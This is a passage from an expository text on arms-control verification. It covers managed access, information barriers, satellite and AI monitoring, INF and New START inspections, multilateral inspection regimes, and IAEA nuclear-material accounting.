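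When inspectors have to enter a sensitive building, the host can use managed access, which means agreed rules on what they may see, carry and measure. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the rules that the two countries tried out in a mock nuclear weapons plant. The host covered sensitive equipment with shrouds and marked areas that the inspectors could not enter. Inspectors handed over their phones and watches, changed into clothes that the host provided and passed through a metal detector. Guards escorted the inspectors, who wrote in numbered notepads that the host collected and read before they left. The host also supplied the measuring equipment, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched.

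### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Warheads are especially hard to inspect because a close look at one could help a country build its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to give other countries that help, so even a willing host could not show inspectors everything. An information barrier is meant to solve this by taking a detailed measurement of a closed container but showing inspectors only whether the contents pass or fail.

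Norway and the United Kingdom tested two prototypes in June 2009, when they acted out dismantling a bomb. They swapped roles to protect real secrets. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power that was scrapping its last ten bombs, and British specialists played inspectors from "Luvania", which had none. Radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the bomb's nuclear core.

Torland took the bomb apart over several days and, at agreed stages, presented a sealed container that it said held the core. A detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays from the container, and software compared them with those expected from cobalt-60. The device showed a green light if enough cobalt-60 was present and a red light if not, then deleted the data.

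The inspectors also had to make sure nobody removed the core between stages. They searched the rooms for hidden radioactive material, which took a lot of time, and sealed the containers. Each seal had glitter scattered at random in glue. The pattern is very hard to copy, so the inspectors could compare photographs to check that nobody had replaced a seal.

Both prototypes worked. The partners later adapted the design to plutonium, to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom's second paper, also called *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), reports tests on real plutonium at Dounreay, Scotland, in 2012. A green light shows only that the container holds the right kind of plutonium. To conclude that the plutonium came from a warhead, inspectors need an unbroken record of where the container has been.

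A harder problem is that both sides must trust the same device. The inspectors worry that a device supplied by the host is rigged to give a passing result, and the host worries that one supplied by the inspectors secretly stores or transmits the measurement. Taking the device apart after use would reassure the inspectors, but the host will not release it because its processor has handled secret data.

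The partners responded by designing the device together from simple commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to replace any part and then take the original away to examine it. Tampering is risky if the host cannot predict which part they will choose. After the measurement, they can examine everything except the data processor. The 2009 exercise did not test whether this would satisfy them, because the inspectors did not authenticate the equipment the host supplied.

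A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, showed that tight security can hinder an inspection. This time Norway inspected, and the British hosts had instructions to put security first and to help only when asked. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. As a result, the inspectors could not identify routes by which someone might remove material, judge whether the seals would work or rule out a faked measurement, and they left without a workable inspection plan.

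An American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed that confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. Participants in a later multinational exercise were more hopeful. The *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* from the IPNDV, a partnership of countries with and without nuclear weapons, reports that they concluded that information barriers and inspection procedures should allow several countries to monitor dismantlement together, although tough challenges remain.

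A supervisory body could in principle serve as an information barrier by examining everything and reporting only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this also depends on trust. The inspected state may fear that spies will infiltrate the body, as American intelligence reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq, and the other parties may fear that it will keep quiet about a violation.

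### Whether better sensors make agreement easier

Better sensors and AI analysis make agreement easier only if they improve detection more than they improve espionage. In the model's terms, they raise p for a given amount of access, but they can also raise A(p), because the watching state learns more about things besides compliance. Vaynman finds that the balance differs from one technology to another.

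Small satellites make agreement easier because they photograph a state whether or not it signs a treaty, so using the pictures for verification exposes nothing more. They can also make inspections less risky, because a base's location is no longer secret once anyone can buy a picture of it. A government can publish a commercial photograph of a violation without revealing what its own spy satellites can see. But a state that knows what satellites can detect can hide from them more easily. In 1979, American officials worried that the Soviet Union had obtained details of their reconnaissance satellites and could use this information to evade the SALT II limits.

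Drones that fly over a country with its consent are more of a problem, because the host cannot be sure where they went or how much detail they recorded. Even piloted flights with agreed cameras caused suspicion. Before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, critics claimed that Russia was using its flights to study American infrastructure.

AI can search satellite images for mobile missiles and seismic records for small nuclear tests much faster than human analysts. It can also combine details that look harmless on their own. Hosts used to know roughly what to conceal, but now they have to guess what another government's software could infer. Daley adds that a host must also consider what future systems could extract from records it hands over today. His example is an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare their largest AI training runs and accept monitoring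 of them. Regular reports of total computer use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A cautious host will therefore share less, which leaves the other side less certain and more likely to demand greater access.

Vaynman also objected that AI failed unpredictably and was easy to fool. AI systems are far more capable now than in 2021, which weakens that objection but strengthens the one about inference.

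The worry about inference applies mainly to monitoring that needs the host's consent. If satellites and AI can verify a limit from outside, better analysis should help, as satellites did with SALT I. For inspections that need consent, Vaynman suggests that rivals develop the monitoring software together from the start, since neither would believe the other's description of a finished product. Daley proposes letting the inspected state check what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. He accepts that nobody has shown this to work against a determined government, and that it would not stop a government from combining the results with intelligence from other sources. Vaynman thinks cameras and human inspectors may remain the main tools of verification, because states already understand how much those tools can reveal.

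## Inspection by the parties themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union first used satellites to check each other's compliance with missile limits. Sixteen years later, they began admitting each other's officers for on-site inspections. Since then they, and later several dozen other states, have developed detailed rules for inspections between rivals.

### Counting from space

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers each had, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Both have the same verification provisions. Each side would use its own national technical means and would not interfere with the other's or deliberately conceal things from them. Neither side had to change existing building or repair practices, so a shipyard that already had a roof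 could keep it, but a state could not start covering its silos.

These promises suited launchers because a missile silo takes months to dig and cannot be moved, and a submarine's launch tubes are visible while it is being built or is in port. Satellite images could not show how many spare missiles were in a shed or how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, and missiles that travelled by road were hard to monitor. Both sides were then learning to put several warheads on one missile, so their warhead totals kept rising while the number of launchers stayed the same.

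SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never brought into force, used a counting rule. If a state had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Each side could observe the other's tests with radar and ships, so nobody had to look inside a silo. The first START treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, went further and credited each type with a fixed number of warheads. Such rules can overstate a force because they count the warheads it could carry rather than those it does carry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that in July 2009 the START data credited the United States with more than 5,900 deployed warheads, while the Pentagon put the real figure below 2,200.

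The parties to each of these agreements could raise complaints in a joint commission, as Podvig and Woolf (2019) describe in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. None of the agreements created an outside body to settle disputes. Most of the commissions' business was technical, and an explanation or a small change of procedure usually settled it. The United States first raised its complaint about the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in the commission for the 1972 agreements.

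### Inspectors at the gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned missiles that could be driven into a forest and hidden, so satellites alone could not verify compliance. On 1 July 1988 an American team landed in Moscow and told its escorts that it wanted to inspect Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in what is now Belarus. Rose Gottemoeller, who later led the American negotiators of the New START treaty, recounts in *New START* that a Soviet team arrived the same day at Travis Air Force Base to begin inspecting missile facilities in California and three other western states.

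The treaty provided for several kinds of visit, each aimed at a different way of cheating.

| Kind of inspection | Period | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 days from 1 July 1988 | Count the missiles and launchers at declared sites and compare them with the declaration |
| Elimination | Until mid-1991 | Watch the other side burn, crush or blow up its missiles |
| Close-out | After a site gave up its missiles | Confirm that nothing banned remained |
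| Short-notice | Thirteen years | Return to current or former missile sites to see that the weapons had not come back |
| Factory gate | Up to thirteen years | Watch what left one missile plant on each side, around the clock |

Under these rules the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors had to give at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival but named the site only after landing. The host then had an hour to stop moving missiles out of the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there.

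Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at the other's factory gates. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, where they used the X-ray scanner described in the previous section. The Soviet inspectors lived near Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The plants mattered because a state that wanted to rebuild a banned force would need a source of new missiles. A secret second factory would have evaded the gate monitors, but it would have been far harder to hide than a few stored missiles.

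Inspectors could not visit places that the other side had never declared, so each government still relied on satellites to monitor them. The treaty made satellite monitoring somewhat easier. Up to six times a year, the United States could name a Soviet base for the permitted SS-25 missile. Within six hours, the Soviet side had to open the garage roofs and park the launchers outside, so that the United States could check by satellite that no SS-20s were among them.

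Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The treaty itself lasted until 2019, when it collapsed in a dispute over a new Russian cruise missile.

START I extended on-site inspection to long-range weapons. The two sides were reducing these weapons rather than abolishing them, so inspectors had to count them. The treaty had a dozen kinds of inspection and exhibition, one of which covered mobile missiles that had left their bases for an exercise. After the exercise, according to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists, the other side could choose at random up to 40 per cent of the bases involved and check that the missiles were back or accounted for.

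New START replaced START I in 2011 and reduced its inspections to two kinds. Each side could make ten Type One inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections at places that held only non-deployed ones, such as storage depots and repair plants. START I had allowed 28 visits a year. New START also did not keep the permanent monitors at the Votkinsk missile plant. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant, so that American satellites could look for it.

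The Heritage Foundation's *New START: Potemkin Village Verification* objects that only two of START I's provisions survived relatively intact. The criticism has some merit for mobile missiles, because notices from Russia replaced American monitors at the factory gate. It has less merit for the number of inspections, because a single Type One inspection both checked a base's declared data and counted warheads, which took two inspections under START I. The New START treaty also let inspectors compare the number of warheads actually on a missile with a declared figure, which START I's counting rule had not provided for.

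### One inspection of a missile base

American inspections of Russian bases started from a database that the two governments exchanged twice a year and updated through notifications between exchanges. It listed the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Every missile and bomber had a permanent serial number, called its unique identifier. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner marked this number on the missile's first stage and canister and displayed it at or near the launcher.

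The identifiers made hiding a missile riskier, because any missile whose number was missing from the database, or was listed at another location, was evidence of a mistake or a violation. Without identifiers, inspectors who found 30 missiles at a base that had declared 30 would learn only that the total was right that day. A missile they had counted could be moved to another base and counted again the next month.

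The United States told Russia at least 32 hours ahead that a team was coming and which of two airports it would use, but not which base it would inspect. The inspectors came from a list of up to 300 names that Russia had already seen, and at least two members of each team had to speak Russian. At the airport, Russian escorts examined the team's equipment to make sure it could be used only for the inspection. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the type of inspection and the base in writing.

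An escort then told the team leader how many deployed missiles were at the base. If fewer than half of the land-based missiles assigned to it were there, the leader could choose another base served by the same airport, or go home without using up one of the year's ten visits. This rule stopped Russia from wasting an inspection by sending the missiles away. If the leader kept to the original base, Russia had to get the team there within 24 hours and could not move missiles out of the inspection area in the meantime.

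At the base the Russians declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that each protect one warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the cones to hide their shape, as long as their number remained obvious. If the host said that an extra object was not a warhead, the inspectors could use a radiation detector to check that it was not nuclear. They also read the identifier of the chosen missile and of every non-deployed missile at the inspection site.

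Finally, the team leader and the escorts wrote a report on what had happened. If either side thought the other had broken the rules and they could not settle the matter on the spot, it could add a statement to the report, and the other could add a reply. Officials in Washington decided whether Russia was complying with the treaty, using the report as one piece of evidence among many.

Russian teams did the same in the United States. When ten Russian inspectors visited the missile fields around Minot, North Dakota, in 2011, the base had 24 hours' notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*. Bomber inspections were simpler, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers and the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. At a rehearsal at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, inspectors were to pick three B-52s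 and spend 15 minutes on each.

One missile per visit is a small sample, and the formula from the section on sampling gives the chance that such visits would detect cheating. Suppose a state with 400 missiles secretly adds two warheads to each of 20 missiles. If the other side makes ten visits in a year, all to missile bases, and picks its missiles at random, it has about a 40 per cent chance of opening at least one of the 20. Over five years the chance rises to 92 per cent. The state would gain 40 warheads, less than 3 per cent of the treaty's limit of 1,550. If it added two warheads to each of 80 missiles, it would gain 160, but the chance of exposure within the first year would be about 90 per cent.

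The real odds would have been lower, since some of the ten visits were to bomber bases and no base had to accept more than two a year. But they would still have made large-scale overloading a poor gamble. The inspections did not cover warheads in storage, which the treaty did not limit.

### Keeping level

In the first treaty year, each side used all 18 of its inspections, and the two exchanged about 1,800 notifications, for instance whenever a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. Gottemoeller told reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that when the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one about a day later. Both sides had teams in the field at the same time when the second year's inspections began.

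This symmetry helped protect the system, because a Russian or American escort who obstructed a visiting team could expect colleagues to be treated the same way within days. It also meant that the system could stop as fast as it had started, since each side's willingness to open its bases depended on the other's.

By the time inspections stopped, the two sides had made 328 visits under New START, and by early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Each side arguably learned more from the notifications than from the visits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, quoting a Senate committee, notes that American analysts could expect to learn over time how each missile and bomber was routinely deployed and maintained. An unexplained departure from that routine would then stand out.

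The treaty's joint commission, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, normally met twice a year, and a party had 15 days to answer a request for a session. The commission could settle ambiguities and adjust procedures, but it had no inspectors of its own. It also could not rule against either party, so a dispute stayed unresolved unless the two parties agreed.

### How New START stopped

Inspections under New START paused in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The United States and Russia extended the treaty in 2021 and discussed restarting visits. In August 2022, after Western sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt from inspection. It argued that restrictions on flights and visas prevented its own inspectors from travelling. The treaty allowed exemptions, but negotiators had written the clause for rare cases such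 as a natural disaster at a base. In November, Russia postponed a session of the treaty's commission that was due to open in Cairo.

In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. His stated reason was that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped sending data and notifications. In *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the U.S. State Department called the suspension legally invalid. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications.

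The inspections ended three years before the limits did, because of a war unrelated to how many missiles either side had. A government that inspects its rival directly needs the rival's consent for every visit, so a dispute over something else can stop the inspections.

American intelligence continued to monitor Russian forces without inspections. The State Department saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits in 2023 or 2024, but said that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* presents this estimate, made without inspections, as a sign of how capable national technical means can be. It is also a sign of their limitations, because it left open whether Russia had breached the central limit, and the United States had no list of Russian missiles and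 their loads to check it against.

Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for one more year, without verification. The United States did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss reports of an informal understanding to stay within the limits for six months. Jeffrey Lewis thought that without verification or even agreed definitions, Russia could "basically do whatever it wants", and that the United States probably could too.

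### What each side can still see

Satellites can now count more than they could in 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, they can observe silos, mobile launchers in their garrisons, submarines in port and bombers on airfields, and a state could hardly hide that it was building a large silo field. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. If a state agreed to open its silo doors as a satellite passed, the other side could also check which silos held missiles.

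Nobody can count warheads by satellite. This is a serious gap because both countries have room for more warheads on their existing missiles. The Federation estimates that the United States could go from 400 to 800 warheads on its land-based missiles, although this would take years, and that it might realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines within months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. From above, a silo or a submarine would look the same before and after. Intelligence agencies may detect signs of the work, such as convoys from a warhead depot or unusual activity at a pier, but they would have to infer a number that inspectors used to count. New START's ban on interfering with satellites has also lapsed.

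The United States and Russia still notify each other of certain missile launches under arrangements that survive from the Cold War, and each staffs a risk reduction centre day and night, as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* describes. China has a launch notification agreement with Russia but none with the United States, though it gave voluntary notice of long-range missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. On the day New START expired, American and Russian officials agreed to reopen a high-level military channel that had been closed since 2021. These contacts reduce the risk that one side mistakes a test for an attack, but they do not help either side count the other's weapons.

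On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons and mentions neither limits nor inspections. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the declaration set no time frame. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, saw no grounds to say that a formal dialogue would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). A week after the summit, Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reported that, according to a Kremlin aide, no separate three-way consultations were planned yet.

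China and the United States last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their officials have also met quietly this year, on the sidelines of other gatherings, to discuss American allegations of Chinese nuclear testing. By early December, China, Russia and the United States had not begun any negotiations on limits with one another, and no inspector had returned to a missile base.

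### Many states, one set of inspectors each

Inspection by the parties is easy to organise between two countries, because each has one rival to watch and both can make the same number of visits. With thirty or more members, somebody has to decide who may inspect whom, and how often.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 avoids that problem by setting no quota. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Each of the 29 states that now have voting rights may appoint observers from among its own nationals. These observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time, enter any station, and inspect ships and aircraft where they load or unload. The same states may also survey the continent from the air. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964, when Soviet leaders were still refusing to let inspectors into their own country.

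Such open access posed little risk to the hosts in Antarctica, because a research station holds few military secrets and the treaty had set aside the question of who owned the land. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors there learned almost nothing except whether the parties were complying. The same access would have been impossible at a missile factory.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, covered tanks and artillery at thousands of places between the Atlantic and the Urals. It divided its members into two groups, roughly NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and allowed each group 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The members destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment and carried out more than 4,000 inspections.

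The number of inspections each state had to accept depended on the size of its forces, measured by its "objects of verification", broadly the military units and depots that held equipment limited by the treaty. In the first 120 days, it had to accept inspections equal to 20 per cent of that number. The rate was then 10 per cent a year while states destroyed their surplus equipment and, after another intensive check, 15 per cent a year. At that last rate, a state with 200 objects had to accept 30 inspections a year. Inspecting states could use part of the quota for challenge inspections of areas where the host had declared nothing. The host could refuse a challenge inspection, but it then had to offer some other assurance that nothing banned was there.

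The Vienna Document, which European states first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, is a political commitment by the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to exchange information about their armed forces each year and to give notice of large exercises. It does not limit weapons. To check compliance, other members can visit a declared unit or inspect an area where they suspect unannounced military activity. The number of visits a state must accept rises with its number of units, up to 15 a year. No state, whatever its size, has to accept more than three area inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

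Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force since 2002, members fly unarmed aircraft carrying agreed cameras over one another's whole territory. The cameras' resolution may be no finer than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. The observing state gives 72 hours' notice, and officers of the host country join the flight. The host may require the observers to use an aircraft it provides. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Portugal had to accept two. Members had flown more than 1,500 missions by the time the United States left in 2020.

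### Who gets to inspect

Most members of these agreements wanted to inspect Russia, and there were never enough inspections there to go round, while hardly any members needed to fly over Portugal. The Vienna Document gave inspections to whoever asked first, so governments tended to send their requests early in the year. Inspections therefore clustered in winter, leaving few for a crisis in the autumn. Open Skies members instead negotiated the next year's flights each autumn, and two or more states could share one flight. NATO set up a committee in 1990 to divide up its members' CFE visits, so that allies would not all ask to inspect the same Russian division.

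A state's allies can also shield it from rivals' inspections by using up its quota, if their own visits count towards the limit. Three allies could in principle exhaust a country's yearly allowance of Vienna Document area inspections. The CFE negotiators limited this by allowing a state no more than five inspections a year of members of its own group. NATO members generally chose not to inspect one another.

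The five-visit rule assumed that members of the same group were allies, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty entered into force. Armenia and Azerbaijan were then in the same group while at war with each other. Hungary and Romania, nominal allies with a history of mistrust, had already agreed on their own mutual observation flights in 1991.

Some states have the right to inspect but cannot afford to use it. An Antarctic inspection needs a ship or long-range aircraft, and a small group of countries has done most of the inspecting. Others take part in joint inspections, such as those by Australia, Peru and the United Kingdom in 2005 and by Argentina and Chile in 2017. In Europe, NATO offered eastern states places on its CFE inspection teams and access to its database of results. Open Skies has the most generous arrangement, since any member can buy a copy of the pictures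 from any flight, even one that has never owned a suitable aircraft.

Arrangements to buy or share photographs and other data give poorer states information, but someone else usually chooses the target. A government that buys photographs of bases that worried Germany may learn little about a base across its own border. It also has fewer analysts to interpret the data, so it may adopt an ally's judgement as well.

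| System | Limit on inspections | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 20 short-notice visits a year for each side, falling to 10 | Inspections ended in 2001, the treaty in 2019 |
| New START | 18 visits a year for each side | No inspections since March 2020; expired in February 2026 |
| Antarctic Treaty | None | Operating |
| CFE Treaty | 15 per cent of a state's declared objects a year | Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and withdrew in 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
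| Vienna Document | Three area inspections a year, plus up to 15 visits to units | Still in use among other states; Russia stopped sending its yearly data in 2023 |
| Open Skies Treaty | A quota of flights for each state | Operating among 32 members, without the United States (left in 2020) and Russia (left in 2021) |

The agreements that Russia left continued in reduced form among states that mostly trust one another, so they now provide the least information about Russia, the country their members most need to monitor. Antarctica is the only place where American, Russian and Chinese observers all still have a treaty right to enter one another's installations.

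## The International Atomic Energy Agency: a supervisory body that counts nuclear material

More than 180 states have promised never to build nuclear weapons, but few have the satellites or analysts to check whether the others are keeping that promise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does much of the checking for all of them. Its inspectors look for missing plutonium and uranium rather than finished bombs, because the plants that produce the material are harder to hide than a bomb workshop. The Agency calls its checks safeguards.

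### Who accepts inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear arsenals because all five had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Every other member must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement and declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The Agency then has a "right and obligation" to make sure that safeguards cover all of that material (IAEA, 2024).

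Under this agreement the Agency may examine a plant's design, read the operator's records, measure the material and install seals and cameras. During routine inspections, its inspectors normally go only to agreed points inside declared plants, and the agreement limits how many days they may spend there. If the Agency thinks a state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection of other places, but it has hardly ever done so. Special inspections are the closest it comes to challenge inspections.

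The five nuclear-weapon states largely escape these checks. Each has volunteered a list of civilian plants, from which the Agency selects a few. In 2024 it checked ten plants across the five countries, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. The *Safeguards annual report 2025* from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, records 31 inspections at four plants. The five can withdraw material from safeguards, and the lists leave out their weapons. They volunteered the lists because West Germany, Japan and others had complained that inspection would burden their own nuclear industries but spare their competitors.

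India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials. North Korea expelled its last inspectors in 2009.

### How the Agency keeps count

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how soon they must notice the loss. The Agency measures material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For uranium, the Agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium is highly enriched once it reaches 20 per cent.

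| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The timeliness goals depend on how much work a state would still have to do to use the material in a weapon. Spent fuel, for example, is intensely radioactive, and the state would first have to dissolve it and separate the plutonium.

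Both sets of numbers are compromises. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics argue that an experienced designer could use less. The one-month goal is also much longer than the Agency's seven-day estimate for plutonium metal. Weekly stocktaking would be safer, but it would cost far more and disrupt the plants.

The accounting starts with the design of the plant. The state and the Agency divide the plant into areas where nuclear material is measured as it enters and leaves, so that none should move in or out unrecorded. The operator logs every receipt and shipment, and the state reports the changes to the Agency each month.

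Inspectors compare these reports with the operator's books and then with the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send small samples to a laboratory. They cannot measure everything, so they use the sampling formula given earlier to decide how many items to check.

Once inspectors have measured a container, they can seal it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they do not have to measure the contents again. Cameras serve the same purpose where material moves, such as in the pond where a reactor's spent fuel cools. The Agency calls this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. If the record is interrupted, inspectors have to measure the material again, and they may not be able to reconstruct what happened in between.

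About once a year the operator takes stock of everything in the plant. The inspectors verify the result and close the books with one equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At an ordinary power station, the difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount inspectors find should be zero, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that they can count. The difference is almost never zero at plants that handle liquids, powders or gases, which have no such items to count.

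### When the books do not balance

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. A plant might start the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg (roughly the annual design capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho), ship 7,950 kg and end the year with 310 kg. The material unaccounted for would be 300 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 310, or 40 kg, enough for five bombs.

The missing 40 kg may be a measurement error, since every figure in the equation is measured, or it may be plutonium that stuck to pipes or went out with the waste. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the year's throughput, the standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A plant that had diverted nothing would then show an apparent loss of 40 kg or more in about three years out of ten.

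To keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing had been stolen. A theft would have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected.

Balancing the material accounts every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. Only about 670 kg passes through in a month, and if the error shrinks in proportion, inspectors could detect a loss of about 22 kg with the same confidence. But a thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram each month would still have 8 kg by the end of the year. Monthly tests also produce more false alarms than a single annual one. If each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a plant with no missing material would have at least one false alarm in nearly half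 of all years.

In 2003 Japan announced that its plant at Tokai had a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium, about 3 per cent of what it had separated in a quarter of a century. Officials later attributed most of it to waste, radioactive decay and earlier overestimates. Because the equation alone cannot rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, the Agency relies heavily at such plants on cameras, seals and sensors that track the liquid in each tank. A thief would have to evade these as well as the accounting.

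### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and before 1991 inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared and found it all there. Iraq was doing undeclared work in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the Agency the right to search anywhere in the country, alongside a special commission for Iraq's other weapons. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries leaving a military base near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The lorries were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate uranium-235. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then abandoned the method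 as inefficient, so few people expected Iraq to revive it. That September another team found documents on the design of a bomb, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days to try to get them back.

Iraq's declaration had been correct but far from complete. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash project to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and make one bomb, counting on the six months between inspections. The war interrupted the work. The inspectors would eventually have discovered the theft through their accounts, but perhaps only after Iraq had its weapon.

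### The Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion

The Agency's board of member states made some changes under the existing agreements. States had been required to send the designs of new plants only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under a rule from 1992 known as modified Code 3.1, they must send them as soon as they decide to build. Inspectors also began wiping surfaces with cotton cloths to collect the microscopic particles that enrichment and reprocessing leave behind. These particles are hard to clean away, and a laboratory can tell from a few of them what kind of material was present.

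Other changes needed states' consent. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A state that signs it must also declare uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. The state can use managed access to protect commercial or military secrets.

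The Protocol limits where and when inspectors can go. To visit a place the state has not declared, the Agency needs a specific question to resolve, and a state that cannot grant access may offer another way to answer it. Even so, the prospect of wider checks can lead a state to disclose past undeclared work. In 2004, after its Protocol came into force, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier.

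The conclusions the Agency can draw about a state each year depend on which agreements are in force. The following account for 2024 is based on JAEA's summary for that year and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

| Agreements in force | States | The Agency's conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
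| The same agreements, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for states with little material | 15 | None |
| Agreements on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities |
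| Voluntary offers (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Safeguarded material at selected plants remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

The conclusion in the first row is the "broader conclusion". According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), it means that the Agency has found no indication that the state diverted declared material, misused declared plants or had any undeclared material or activities. Because the conclusion rests on what the Agency found, its value depends on how likely the Agency would have been to notice a hidden programme, which is far harder to estimate than the chance of finding a broken seal in a known store.

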